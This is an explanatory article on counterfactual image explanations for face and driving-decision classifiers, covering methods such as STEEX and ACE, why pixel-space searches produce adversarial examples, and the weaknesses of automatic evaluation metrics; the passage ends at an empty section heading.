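# Counterfactual explanations steered by semantics for image classifiers and driving models

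## What a counterfactual image is and why searching pixels fails

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an edited copy of an input image that makes the classifier give a different answer. A person compares the copy with the original to see what the answer depended on. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) states the usual requirements that the edit be minimal and the result look realistic. Many methods since 2022 try to meet both by limiting the edit to things people have names for, such as a traffic light, a parked car or a smile.

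*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) gives a driving example. A trained network with fixed weights, called the decision model, receives a photograph of the road ahead and outputs either "stop" or "move forward". For one photograph, the query image, it outputs "stop". The counterfactual image is an altered version of that photograph for which the model outputs "move forward", the target class. The street keeps its structure, but the traffic light has turned green and the brake lights of the car ahead have gone out. These changes together are enough to flip the decision, but the image doesn't show whether either would be enough alone.

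Counterfactual explanations came to machine learning from a legal debate about automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that institutions could offer them to the people they make decisions about. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The applicant can use that information without knowing how the model works. They described the ideal counterfactual as the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, but thought that offering several different counterfactuals would often be more helpful.

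They also warned that one counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on it. Similarly, an edit that changes a traffic light to green is no evidence that the pedestrians in the picture were irrelevant.

### Where a model looks and what matters there

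The more common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels or regions with the most influence on the output. For the stopped car, it might highlight the traffic light, but as Jacob and colleagues point out, it would not show whether the red colour was decisive. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds that a map can highlight a pedestrian without showing whether it matters that the person is facing the car or turned away. It also cites earlier work in which some saliency maps barely depended on the model and acted more like edge detectors.

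Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, rates saliency methods as low on interpretability and not faithful to the model, and counterfactuals as average on interpretability and faithful. Zablocki co-wrote both *STEEX* and *OCTET*, so these ratings are not neutral, though he also notes in the same slides that saliency maps are easy to compute. The faithfulness rating has a sound basis, because the decision model has processed both the original and the edited image and its outputs differ. The viewer still has to work out which part of the edit changed the output.

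### The objective

Jacob and colleagues write the search for a counterfactual image as a minimisation over images x:

minimise over x: decision loss(M(x), y) + λ · distance(query, x)

Here M is the decision model and y the target class. The decision loss is the negative logarithm of the probability M gives the target class, so it falls towards zero as that probability nears one. A 10 per cent chance of "move forward" gives a loss of about 2.3, and a 90 per cent chance about 0.1. The distance term grows as the edited image departs from the query. In its simplest form it is the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. The number λ weights the distance term, so a larger λ penalises each unit of change more. Wachter and colleagues put λ on the decision term instead and raised it until the output came close enough to the target, so a large λ in their formula has the opposite effect.

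The search works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts the image instead of the classifier's weights. An optimiser computes how the total would change if each pixel value rose slightly, moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the classifier worked about equally well.

### Why the search returns noise

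This works reasonably well on tables of loan or exam data, but on photographs it tends to return an adversarial example, an image that looks identical to the query but that the classifier assigns to the target class.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an account that needs only arithmetic. Take the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products into a score; a positive score means "move forward". A colour image of 512×256 pixels, the size in both *STEEX* and *OCTET*, holds 512 × 256 × 3 = 393,216 values. Let the values run from 0 to 1 and let the weights have an average size of 0.001. Now shift every value by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. Every shift then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

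0.01 × 0.001 × 393,216 ≈ 3.9

A shift of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too little for a person to notice. If the score passes through the logistic function, a rise from −2 to +1.9 lifts the probability of "move forward" from 12 to 87 per cent. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its positive and negative shifts mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size, the typical change would be about 0.006.

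A person would accept repainting a traffic light green as an explanation. Suppose the light covers 10 by 20 pixels, or 600 values across three colour channels. If each value moves by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score, and the weights there are 0.01, ten times the average, the score rises by 600 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3, less than the noise achieved. The squared distance from the query is 600 × 0.25 = 150 for the repainted light and only about 39 for the noise. The noise is therefore better on both terms of the objective, so a better optimiser would not help.

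Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that made the model more likely to err raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits, and its pattern has no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave much less linearly along the adversarial direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, lists several rival explanations. In one of them, Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial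 patterns are real regularities in the training data that are useful for prediction but that people don't use. If they are right, the methods described later have a problem, because a method that rules out these invisible patterns would omit part of what the model relies on and give a readable but incomplete explanation.

### What separates an explanation from an attack

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ very little formally. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that both fields define their object as the nearest input that gets a different output. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent.

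Wachter and colleagues had already given two reasons why adversarial examples do not explain a classifier's decision. First, the attack literature used the wrong distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. Second, the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had flipped classifiers by changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible edit, and this still explains nothing. Adversarial images also keep working after someone prints and photographs them, so it is hard to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argue instead that income and exam grades mean something to the person who receives the explanation, while the redness of one pixel does not.

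Freiesleben distinguishes the two differently. An adversarial example must be misclassified, as when the light is still red but the model now outputs "move forward". A counterfactual may be classified correctly or not, but it must be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example can be somewhat further away. This definition is cleaner, but it is little help in building a method, because the optimiser has no access to the true label of an image it generates. Browne and Swift's answer is more practical, because a method can restrict which variables the optimiser changes.

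They saw two ways to get meaningful variables for a deep network: give it meaningful inputs or interpret its hidden units. The methods for driving scenes and faces mostly take the variables from a separate generative model instead. The point about possible worlds then applies again, because such a model has learned what real images look like.

### Searching a generator instead

A generator G is a network that turns a latent code z, a list of numbers, into an image. If it has trained on street photographs, its outputs look like street photographs. The search can then run over codes, with x = G(z):

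minimise over z: decision loss(M(G(z)), y) + λ · distance(z of the query, z)

The first step is to find a code z whose image G(z) reproduces the query. The optimiser then passes G(z) to the decision model M, backpropagates the loss through M and the generator G to z, changes z slightly and repeats. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The noise in the worked example requires 393,216 values to change independently, so a generator that draws streets from a much shorter list of numbers can hardly produce it. The results stay on or near the data manifold, the set of images that resemble the training data.

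How well this works depends on the generator. If G cannot reproduce the query closely, the starting image may already get a different decision, which makes the comparison worthless. Zemni and colleagues guard against this by also matching the decision model's internal features when they look for the starting code. An explanation also cannot show anything that G cannot draw. If G renders distant road signs as a blur, no search over its codes will show that the decision depended on a sign.

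Three families of generator recur:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which maps an image to a probability distribution over codes, together with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training also keeps the codes spread over a common region, which, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, prevents the large empty gaps that a plain autoencoder can leave.
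- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator accepts as real.
- A diffusion model trains on images that a fixed procedure has corrupted step by step into pure noise. It learns to reverse the corruption, so it can start from fresh noise and arrive at a new image.

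Zemni and colleagues found the images from an early VAE-based method too poor to interpret easily. They thought the first diffusion-based methods produced better images but gave less control over the variety of explanations.

*FiRe* (2026) mentions methods that work without a generator by staying in pixel space and forcing the change to be sparse and local, though the single-pixel attacks suggest that sparsity alone is not enough. He and Gori drop the classifier instead. They learn what distinguishes two sets of images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people, and swap only those factors, so that a classifier's biases cannot affect the result. This shows how the classes differ in the data, but someone checking a particular model for flaws needs an explanation that reflects that model's biases.

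### Limiting the edit to things with names

A realistic edit can still be hard to interpret. Jacob and colleagues list some of the changes that could flip a driving decision: the colour of the lights, the road markings, the visibility, a new pedestrian, or an obstacle where a car had been. An unconstrained generator may change several of these at once, so the viewer cannot tell which one mattered. A semantic constraint limits the edit to units a person can name, and the methods differ mainly in which unit they use.

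Some methods edit regions. They start from a semantic layout, a map that labels every pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on, and change how a category looks while keeping its outline fixed. Others edit objects, so a car can move, appear or vanish. A third group changes attributes or concepts, such as the apparent age of a face. The most recent methods pass a phrase, such as "add traffic in the left lane", to an image editor. What a method edits limits the explanations it can produce. Zemni and colleagues object that with a fixed layout, no counterfactual can show that a car's position mattered.

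### The faces and streets behind the experiments

Most of the experiments use a few datasets. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, which has about 200,000 portraits, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the person is smiling or young. Methods usually process these portraits at 128×128 pixels. *MaskGAN* (2019) introduced CelebAMask-HQ, which has 30,000 sharper portraits in which annotators outlined 19 classes by hand, such as skin, nose, hair and hat. Faces are the easy case because each image has one centred subject, and the same parts appear in roughly the same places.

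*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 driving videos of 40 seconds each, from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. The videos cover varied weather, and about as many were recorded by night as by day. Only 10,000 images have a category label for every pixel, which matters for methods that need a semantic layout.

The driving decisions come from an extension called BDD-OIA. For *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) picked 22,924 five-second clips with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and chose from 21 reasons. Because turning scenes were rare, Xu and colleagues merged lane changes into the turns, so "left"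 covers both.

These labels record what the car could do, and several can be true at once. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024), [1,1,0,0] means the car can move forward or slow down. Jacob and colleagues explain a single classifier that separates "move forward" from "stop". Zemni and colleagues explain classifiers that make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each of the four actions, so a flip on "left" in their work means the model's prediction of whether the car could go left has changed.

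The "driving models" in this classic work are therefore image classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, divide the work of an autonomous vehicle into perception, localisation, planning and control, and a classifier of this kind neither plans a route nor steers. The workers labelled clips, but the original protocol, as *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes, gives the model only the last frame, which does not show motion, such as the speed of the car ahead. A counterfactual image can expose a flaw in such a classifier, but it does not show whether a vehicle's full driving system shares that flaw.

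## How edited images are scored automatically

Papers that propose a new way of making counterfactual images nearly always use automatic scores to compare it with older methods. These scores measure validity (whether the decision changed), closeness to the query image, and realism. They are cheap because they need no human participants, and most claims that one method beats another are based on them.

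### Validity: flip rate and COUT

The flip rate is the fraction of attempts in which the decision model assigns the edited image to the target class. A higher rate is better. Most papers compute their other scores only on the successful edits, so a method that fails on difficult images can look better than it is.

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) compared their method, DiME, with DiVE, an older one built on a variational autoencoder. DiVE's paper gave no flip rate. When they reran DiVE, it flipped only 44.6 per cent of the decisions about smiling. Setting the search to 100 steps raised the rate to 92.0 per cent, but a recognition network then matched 73.4 per cent of faces to the original person, compared with the 97.3 per cent reported in DiVE's paper.

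A high flip rate also does not show that an explanation is good, since a successful adversarial example counts as a flip. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) therefore adds a non-adversarial rate, the share of flips that count as genuine. Networks that output a number have no decision to flip. For a network that estimates age, *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) trains a second age estimator and measures how much the two networks' estimates differ for the edited face. A small difference suggests that the edit changed features that both networks use to estimate age, rather than features that affect only one of them.

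Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, introduced a finer measure called COUT, for counterfactual transition. It starts from the query image and pastes in pixels from the edited image in batches, the most strongly changed first. After each batch the decision model scores the mixed image, which gives one curve for the target class and one for the original class. COUT is the difference between the areas under the two curves:

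COUT = A(target class) − A(original class)

A(y) = (1/T) · Σ ½ [p_y(x_t) + p_y(x_t+1)], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

Here x_0 is the query image, x_T is the complete counterfactual image, and p_y is the probability the model gives to class y. As *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains, the result lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means a sparse change was enough to flip the output.

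Suppose there are four batches and two classes. For one edit, the target probability starts at 0.1 and is 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 after the successive batches. The area is 0.775 for the target class and 0.225 for the original class, so COUT is 0.55. For another edit, the probability starts at 0.1 and is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so COUT is −0.4. Both edits flip the decision and end at the same confidence, but the second needs nearly all of its pixels to flip it.

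*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) interprets DiME's negative COUT as a sign that the classifier lacked confidence in the flip. But as the example shows, a confident flip that depends on many small changes also gives a negative score. COUT also relies on the model's scores for half-pasted images, which may mean little because these images are unlike anything in the training data. And a single-pixel attack would get an extremely good COUT score, because its whole effect comes with the first batch.

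### Closeness to the query image

LPIPS compares two images using a network trained on photographs. The network turns each image into feature maps at several depths, and LPIPS adds up the squared differences between the two images' maps, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A lower score between a query image and its edited version is better.

Researchers also use LPIPS to measure diversity, where higher is better. They generate several counterfactuals for one query image and average the LPIPS between them. DiME scored 0.213 and DiVE 0.044, although DiVE has an explicit diversity term and DiME has only random noise. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, object that DiME's score is inflated because the method often alters the background. Their method, which confines edits to regions that affect the decision, scores 0.040. A higher diversity score may therefore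 only reflect more irrelevant changes.

For portraits, the usual test is whether the edited face still belongs to the same person. A face recognition network turns the original and edited images into feature vectors. The pair passes if the cosine similarity between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds 0.5. Face verification accuracy is the share of pairs that pass.

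The threshold makes verification accuracy a coarse measure. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) found that DiME and their newer method, ACE, had similar accuracy on CelebA's smile task, at 98.3 and 99.9 per cent. They proposed averaging the similarities instead of applying a threshold, and called this score face similarity. It showed a clear difference between the methods, with 0.73 for DiME and 0.87 for ACE.

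Both face scores also penalise some edits that ought to be large. Ageing changes a face, so a convincing edit from age 20 to 80 should lose some similarity. Ha and Bender compared a method that mostly changed skin texture with one that also changed the shape of the face. The method that also changed shape had lower verification accuracy (80.1 per cent against 93.1 per cent), but its edits matched the independent age estimator's results more closely.

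SimSiam similarity extends the idea to images without faces. SimSiam is a network trained without labels to match the features of differently altered copies of the same picture. The score is again a cosine similarity, and higher is better. The ACE paper checked it on portraits by ranking random image pairs, DiME's edits and two stages of ACE's edits. SimSiam similarity gave the same order as face similarity.

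That is weak evidence for using SimSiam similarity on street scenes. It also shows smaller differences between methods. On the age task, DiME and ACE scored 0.66 and 0.77 on face similarity, but 0.938 and 0.942 on SimSiam similarity. SimSiam is trained on altered copies of images, some with shifted colours, so it learns partly to ignore colour. This is a drawback for driving models, where the decisive edit may turn a red light green.

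None of these scores separates the deliberate edit from a generator's failure to copy the query image. Research on causal image generation has a test for this failure. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines composition as the pixel error that remains when the generator is told to change nothing, and reversibility as the error that remains after making an edit and then undoing it. The composition test would especially suit counterfactual explanations, because a method with a high composition error has altered the image before the search for an explanation begins.

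### Counting changed attributes

The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) expresses sparsity in terms a person can name. It relies on an oracle, a separate network that answers yes or no for each of CelebA's 40 attributes. For N pairs of images,

MNAC = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_a [O_a(edited image i) ≠ O_a(query image i)]

where O_a is the oracle's answer for attribute a, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Lower is supposed to be better. Here is an invented example with four faces and five attributes, in which +1 means that the oracle's answer went from no to yes and −1 the reverse:

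| Edit | Smiling | High cheekbones | Mouth slightly open | Young | Eyeglasses | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A, add smile | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Face B, add smile | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Face C, remove smile | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Face D, remove smile | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The total is 9 changes over 4 faces, so MNAC is 2.25. The target attribute counts too, so an edit that changes only the smile scores 1.

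Now suppose face D looks no older and the oracle made a mistake. The correct value is then 2.0. Such errors add up over all 40 attributes, so if the oracle wrongly reverses 2 per cent of its answers, MNAC rises by 0.8. The published MNAC values for ACE and MaskDiME on CelebA's smile task differ by only 0.16.

Correlations between attributes are a deeper problem. Smiling and high cheekbones often occur together in portraits, so an oracle may learn to predict high cheekbones from the mouth. Its cheekbone prediction for face A would then change even if the edit touched only the mouth. Jeanneret and colleagues (2022) criticise treating the attributes as independent when using a classifier trained on such data.

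They also question whether a low MNAC is desirable at all. A method that can edit only the main feature a classifier relies on would get a better MNAC than one that reveals every spurious feature, but the user would learn less from it. In their later work on ACE, the edited images suggested that a smile classifier relied on high cheekbones, and a photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones confirmed it. Edits that reveal this flaw worsen the method's MNAC.

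Their remedy is the correlation difference (CD). For a target attribute q it compares two sets of correlations:

CD = Σ_a | c(q, a) − c_edit(q, a) |

The first term, c(q, a), is the correlation between the labels for q and a in the dataset. The second is the correlation between the changes the oracle recorded in q and in a. In the table, the changes in smiling are (+1, +1, −1, −1) and those in cheekbones are (+1, 0, −1, 0), which gives a correlation of 0.71. If the dataset's labels correlate at 0.6, cheekbones add 0.11 to the sum, and a lower sum is better.

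DiME scored only slightly better than the 100-step version of DiVE on CD (2.30 against 2.36), although its advantage on MNAC was larger (3.72 against 4.63). But CD still depends on the oracle, and it uses the dataset as its reference point. If a classifier has learned to ignore cheekbones, a faithful explanation should leave them unchanged, but it would get a worse CD score for doing so. The term is also used inconsistently. Qiao and colleagues describe CD as the average number of non-target attributes that change unintentionally, which is closer to MNAC.

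### Realism: FID and split FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. An image classifier called Inception converts every image into 2,048 feature values. For each set, FID takes the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, C, which records how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the real images, and mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1.5 in the edited ones, the distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Lower is better, and two identical sets score 0.

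Papers on counterfactual images usually compute FID between the edited images and their original query images. A method that changed nothing would get a perfect score, and one that changed only a few pixels would come close. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced split FID in the ACE paper to correct this. They randomly split the dataset in half, edit the images in one half, and compare them with the unedited images in the other. They repeat this ten times and report the mean.

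The correction can change how two methods compare. On the smile task in CelebA-HQ, the standard dataset of sharper portraits, FID was 18.1 for DiME and 3.2 for ACE, but split FID was much closer, at 27.7 and 20.2. On the age task, one version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8).

Split FID reduces the advantage of tiny edits but does not remove it. The best score a method can expect is the distance between two random halves of the real photographs, and unedited images reach that score. Images with a faint adversarial pattern that hardly affects their Inception features would score almost as well. Guo and colleagues report both FID and split FID, and still list bias from large unmodified regions as a limitation of their evaluation.

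*CounterFlow* (2026) reports two FIDs, one against real images of the target class and one against the source images. Unedited copies of the source images would score perfectly on the second but poorly on the first. The experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of ten kinds of object), where the classes look different. Streets where a car should stop look much like streets where it can go, so the first FID would probably be less informative for driving scenes.

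FID also depends heavily on the number of images used. In 2022, Jeanneret and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for DiME in their main comparison, but about 50 when they tested its components on a small sample. They warn that FID is strongly biased for small samples, and they gave every variant there the same number of images. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments on pairs of animal classes, every flip rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each may rest on as few as 30 images. FID uses a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far more than 30 images can determine.

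### What remains for street scenes

Streets have no identity to verify and no standard list of 40 attributes. Face verification accuracy, face similarity, MNAC and CD therefore drop out, and driving papers depend mainly on flip rate, FID and LPIPS. Since ACE, some have added split FID, COUT and SimSiam similarity. These are the scores that Guo and colleagues collected for BDD100K, where the decision is whether to move forward or slow down:

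| Method | FID | Split FID | SimSiam similarity | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 58.8 | – | – | – | 99.5 |
| DiME | 7.9 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 90.5 |
| ACE, version with absolute pixel distance | 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 99.9 |
| MaskDiME | 3.2 | 7.9 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 100.0 |

ACE has the best FID, split FID and SimSiam similarity. In its paper's examples, it flips decisions by adding traffic-light colours to buildings. These edits may reveal that the classifier reacts to a green spot anywhere in the picture, or they may be close to adversarial patches. None of the metrics in the table helps distinguish these possibilities.

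The scores also cover the whole image, while the object that determines the decision may be very small. A traffic light of 10 by 20 pixels takes up about 0.15 per cent of a 512×256 image, so FID and SimSiam similarity mostly measure how well a method has preserved everything else. An oracle for street scenes could detect more useful properties, such as whether the light is red or the left lane is free. It might be trained on the 21 reasons that crowd workers chose from for BDD-OIA, but it would have the same problems as the oracle for faces.

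### A vision-language model as judge

To better approximate human judgement, Qiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to rate the edits made by their method, CECAS. The model rated validity, sparsity, proximity and realism from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the four. CECAS scored highest on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, the driving task, ACE scored 7.86, CECAS 7.77 and DiME 4.07.

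These scores deserve little weight. Qiao and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings, and the prompt for the driving task describes the street photographs as "animal images". Averaging the four scores equally also hides any trade-off between them.

Even with a better prompt, a more basic problem would remain. The validity question is only about whether the picture convincingly shows the target attribute, such as a street where traffic is moving, and the prompt gives no information about the decision model. If a green patch on a wall makes a classifier switch to "move forward", the edit has exposed a flaw in the classifier, but a sensible judge would give it a low validity score. A judge of this kind can assess whether an edit looks natural and leaves unrelated things alone, but not whether it explains the decision, because that depends on the classifier.

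### The lack of a common benchmark

Counterfactual images have no shared benchmark with a fixed test set and one implementation of every score. The closest equivalent is the ACE paper's protocol, which Guo and colleagues follow on five datasets, reporting nearly every measure described above. Other recent papers use different sets of measures. Qiao and colleagues use LPIPS but not MNAC or face verification accuracy, while Ha and Bender use those two but not LPIPS.

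Authors also often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers, which is only safe if everyone computes them the same way. Qiao and colleagues reran DiME and ACE with the published classifiers and diffusion models and got very different results. On the CelebA-HQ smile task, ACE's flip rate was 77.5 per cent, against 95 per cent in the figures Guo and colleagues copied. DiME's COUT was −0.28, against 0.65 in the ACE paper. The order on split FID also reversed. ACE had the better score in the ACE paper (20.2 against DiME's 27.7), but DiME had the better score in the rerun (26.8 against ACE's 38.2).

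When a paper copies results from earlier work, even a single row can mix numbers from different sources. For one version of ACE on CelebA's age task, Guo and colleagues list the same FID, split FID, MNAC and CD as the original paper, but a flip rate of 77.5 per cent instead of 99.35. Small differences between methods in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better unless the same team ran all the methods.

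The problem extends beyond images. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on scoring explanations of AI models, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. *CEL* (2026) offers a common benchmark for counterfactual explanations, with 14 methods and 18 datasets. However, its abstract mentions no image data, and its measures of realism rely on density and outlier detection.

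Reporting more scores may not help much either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested how well combinations of automatic measures predict the ratings people give to the same explanations. Adding measures did not improve predictions on new data and often made them worse.

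## Changing the appearance of labelled regions

STEEX, the method used for the street scene at the start, changes how the labelled parts of a picture look but does not change their outlines. Jacob and colleagues fixed the layout so that viewers have fewer differences to sort through.

### From photograph to codes and back

The method needs three networks besides the decision model, and their weights stay fixed during the search. First, the segmentation network DeepLabV3 assigns a category to every pixel of the query image, which produces the semantic layout. For street scenes, Jacob and colleagues trained it on the 10,000 BDD100K images that have a label for every pixel, using 20 categories such as road, truck, car and tree. For portraits, they used the 19 categories of CelebAMask-HQ. Once trained, this network lets the method work on unlabelled photographs.

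An encoder then summarises the look of each category in a separate latent code. The encoder and the generator follow a design that Zhu, Abdal and colleagues introduced in *SEAN* (2019) for editing photographs region by region. The encoder turns the picture into 512 feature maps and averages each map over all positions with the same label. The averages over the traffic-light positions, for example, form the traffic-light code. Averaging deliberately discards shape and position, because the layout already records them. A category that doesn't appear in the picture gets a code of zeros.

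Representing a street scene with 20 categories takes 20 × 512 = 10,240 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the 393,216 pixel values that an unrestricted search could change.

The generator rebuilds the picture from the layout and the codes. In each of its main layers it copies every code to all the positions that carry that category's label. From this map it computes a scale γ and a shift β for every position and channel, and applies them to the layer's current value h:

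new h = γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Both γ and β are weighted sums of a value computed from the codes and one computed from the layout alone. Changing the traffic-light code therefore alters γ and β mainly where the traffic lights are, and the generator redraws the lights while the rest of the street stays nearly the same. The best earlier generator of this type had a single code for the whole picture, so it could not change the lights separately.

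Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder and generator together to reproduce each photograph from its own layout and codes. Jacob and colleagues did the same for street scenes and for the small CelebA portraits. For the sharper portraits, they reused the original SEAN weights, according to their published code. This training does not involve the decision model, so one generator can be used with every classifier that works on the same kind of image.

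### The search

With S for the layout of the query image and z for the collection of codes, the objective is

minimise over z: −log p_y(G(S, z)) + λ · Σ_c ‖z_c(query) − z_c‖²

where p_y is again the probability of the target class, and the sum runs over the categories c. The search starts from the query image's own codes and changes only those. Jacob and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and set λ to 0.3.

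With λ = 0.3, raising the probability of "move forward" from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the first term by about 2.2. The total loss therefore falls only if the codes move by a total squared distance of less than 2.2 / 0.3, or about 7.3.

Jacob and colleagues explain in their supplement that they set λ, the weight on the distance term, to 0.3 because it was the highest value at which more than 99.5 per cent of the edits on training images still flipped the decision. A lower λ gave more confident flips but moved the edited picture further from the original. Without the distance term, many edited portraits no longer passed as the same person.

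Squaring the changes in the distance term affects which explanation the optimiser produces. Suppose the decision model's score must rise by 5, and that it rises by 2 for each unit of change in the traffic-light code and by 1 for each unit in the car code. Changing the light alone takes 2.5 units, a squared distance of 6.25. Changing the light by 2 units and the car by 1 gives the same rise with a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5, so minimising the distance favours changing both, even though changing the light alone would be enough. If the distance were the plain sum of the changes, changing the light alone would give the smaller distance, 2.5 against 3. Zemni and colleagues later used absolute differences in OCTET to keep the number of changed objects small.

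### Letting the user choose what may change

This may be why the traffic light and the brake lights changed together in the scene at the start, which left open whether either change would have been enough alone. Jacob and colleagues answer such questions with the region-targeted counterfactual. The user names one or more categories, and the optimiser updates only their codes. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change in the same scene, it turned green and the model switched to "move forward", even though a stopped car with its brake lights on still blocked the way. So the green light was sufficient in that scene. They present this behaviour as the kind of safety problem that targeted explanations can expose.

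The evidence comes from a single scene. The paper doesn't report how often a green light overrides a stopped car, or flip rates for targeted edits in general. The model also sees only one frame, so brake lights are one of the few signs it has that the car isn't moving. Counting how often this happens in scenes with both a red light and a braking car would show whether the classifier does it regularly or this scene is a borderline case. The method could produce that count without modification.

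In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) went further, arguing that every counterfactual image should have such a restriction. Their example is an edit that turns a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by changing its head and feathers, the branch, and even the photograph's copyright caption. A viewer who sees all these changes can easily settle on the one they expected to matter.

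Targeting also helps with faces. In three portraits, Jacob and colleagues explained a classifier that decides whether a person is young, first by changing only the skin, neck and nose, and then by changing only the hair and eyebrows. The skin edits mostly added wrinkles, and the hair edits turned the hair slightly grey. These are the probabilities of "young":

| Portrait | Original | Skin, neck and nose changed | Hair and eyebrows changed |
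|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Every edit flips the decision, but the skin edits do so by a wider margin. Jacob and colleagues cautiously suggest that the classifier may rely mostly on skin texture. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same distance in two codes may not produce the same amount of visible change, and the generator may be better at drawing wrinkles than grey hair.

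### Coloured gleams on buildings

On street scenes, Jacob and colleagues targeted traffic lights, cars, the road and buildings in turn. Changing the traffic lights or brake lights often flipped the model's decision, as it should. More surprisingly, green gleams on building façades changed the decision to "move forward", and red gleams changed it to "stop". The researchers concluded that the model needs more investigation before anyone deploys it.

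As with ACE's similar edits, the classifier may react to a coloured spot almost anywhere in the picture, or the optimiser may have found something close to an adversarial pattern. An adversarial pattern is less likely here than in an unrestricted pixel search, because the edit is visible and its colours match the decisions they produce.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on the classifier that Jacob and colleagues had trained, but used a diffusion model instead of SEAN. Two quite different generators therefore revealed the same weakness, which suggests that it is in the classifier. Both tests used the same classifier, so the results provide little evidence about other driving models. Pasting a green sign onto the buildings in ordinary photographs would test the weakness more directly, because it needs no generator.

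The supplement has a weaker example. When the decision changed from "stop" to "move forward" in one scene, the brake lights of the car directly ahead faded more than those of a car to the side. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to attend more to the car in front. But both cars share one code, so the optimiser could not directly change one without changing the other. The difference may only reflect how the generator draws larger and smaller cars from the same code.

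### Comparison with older methods

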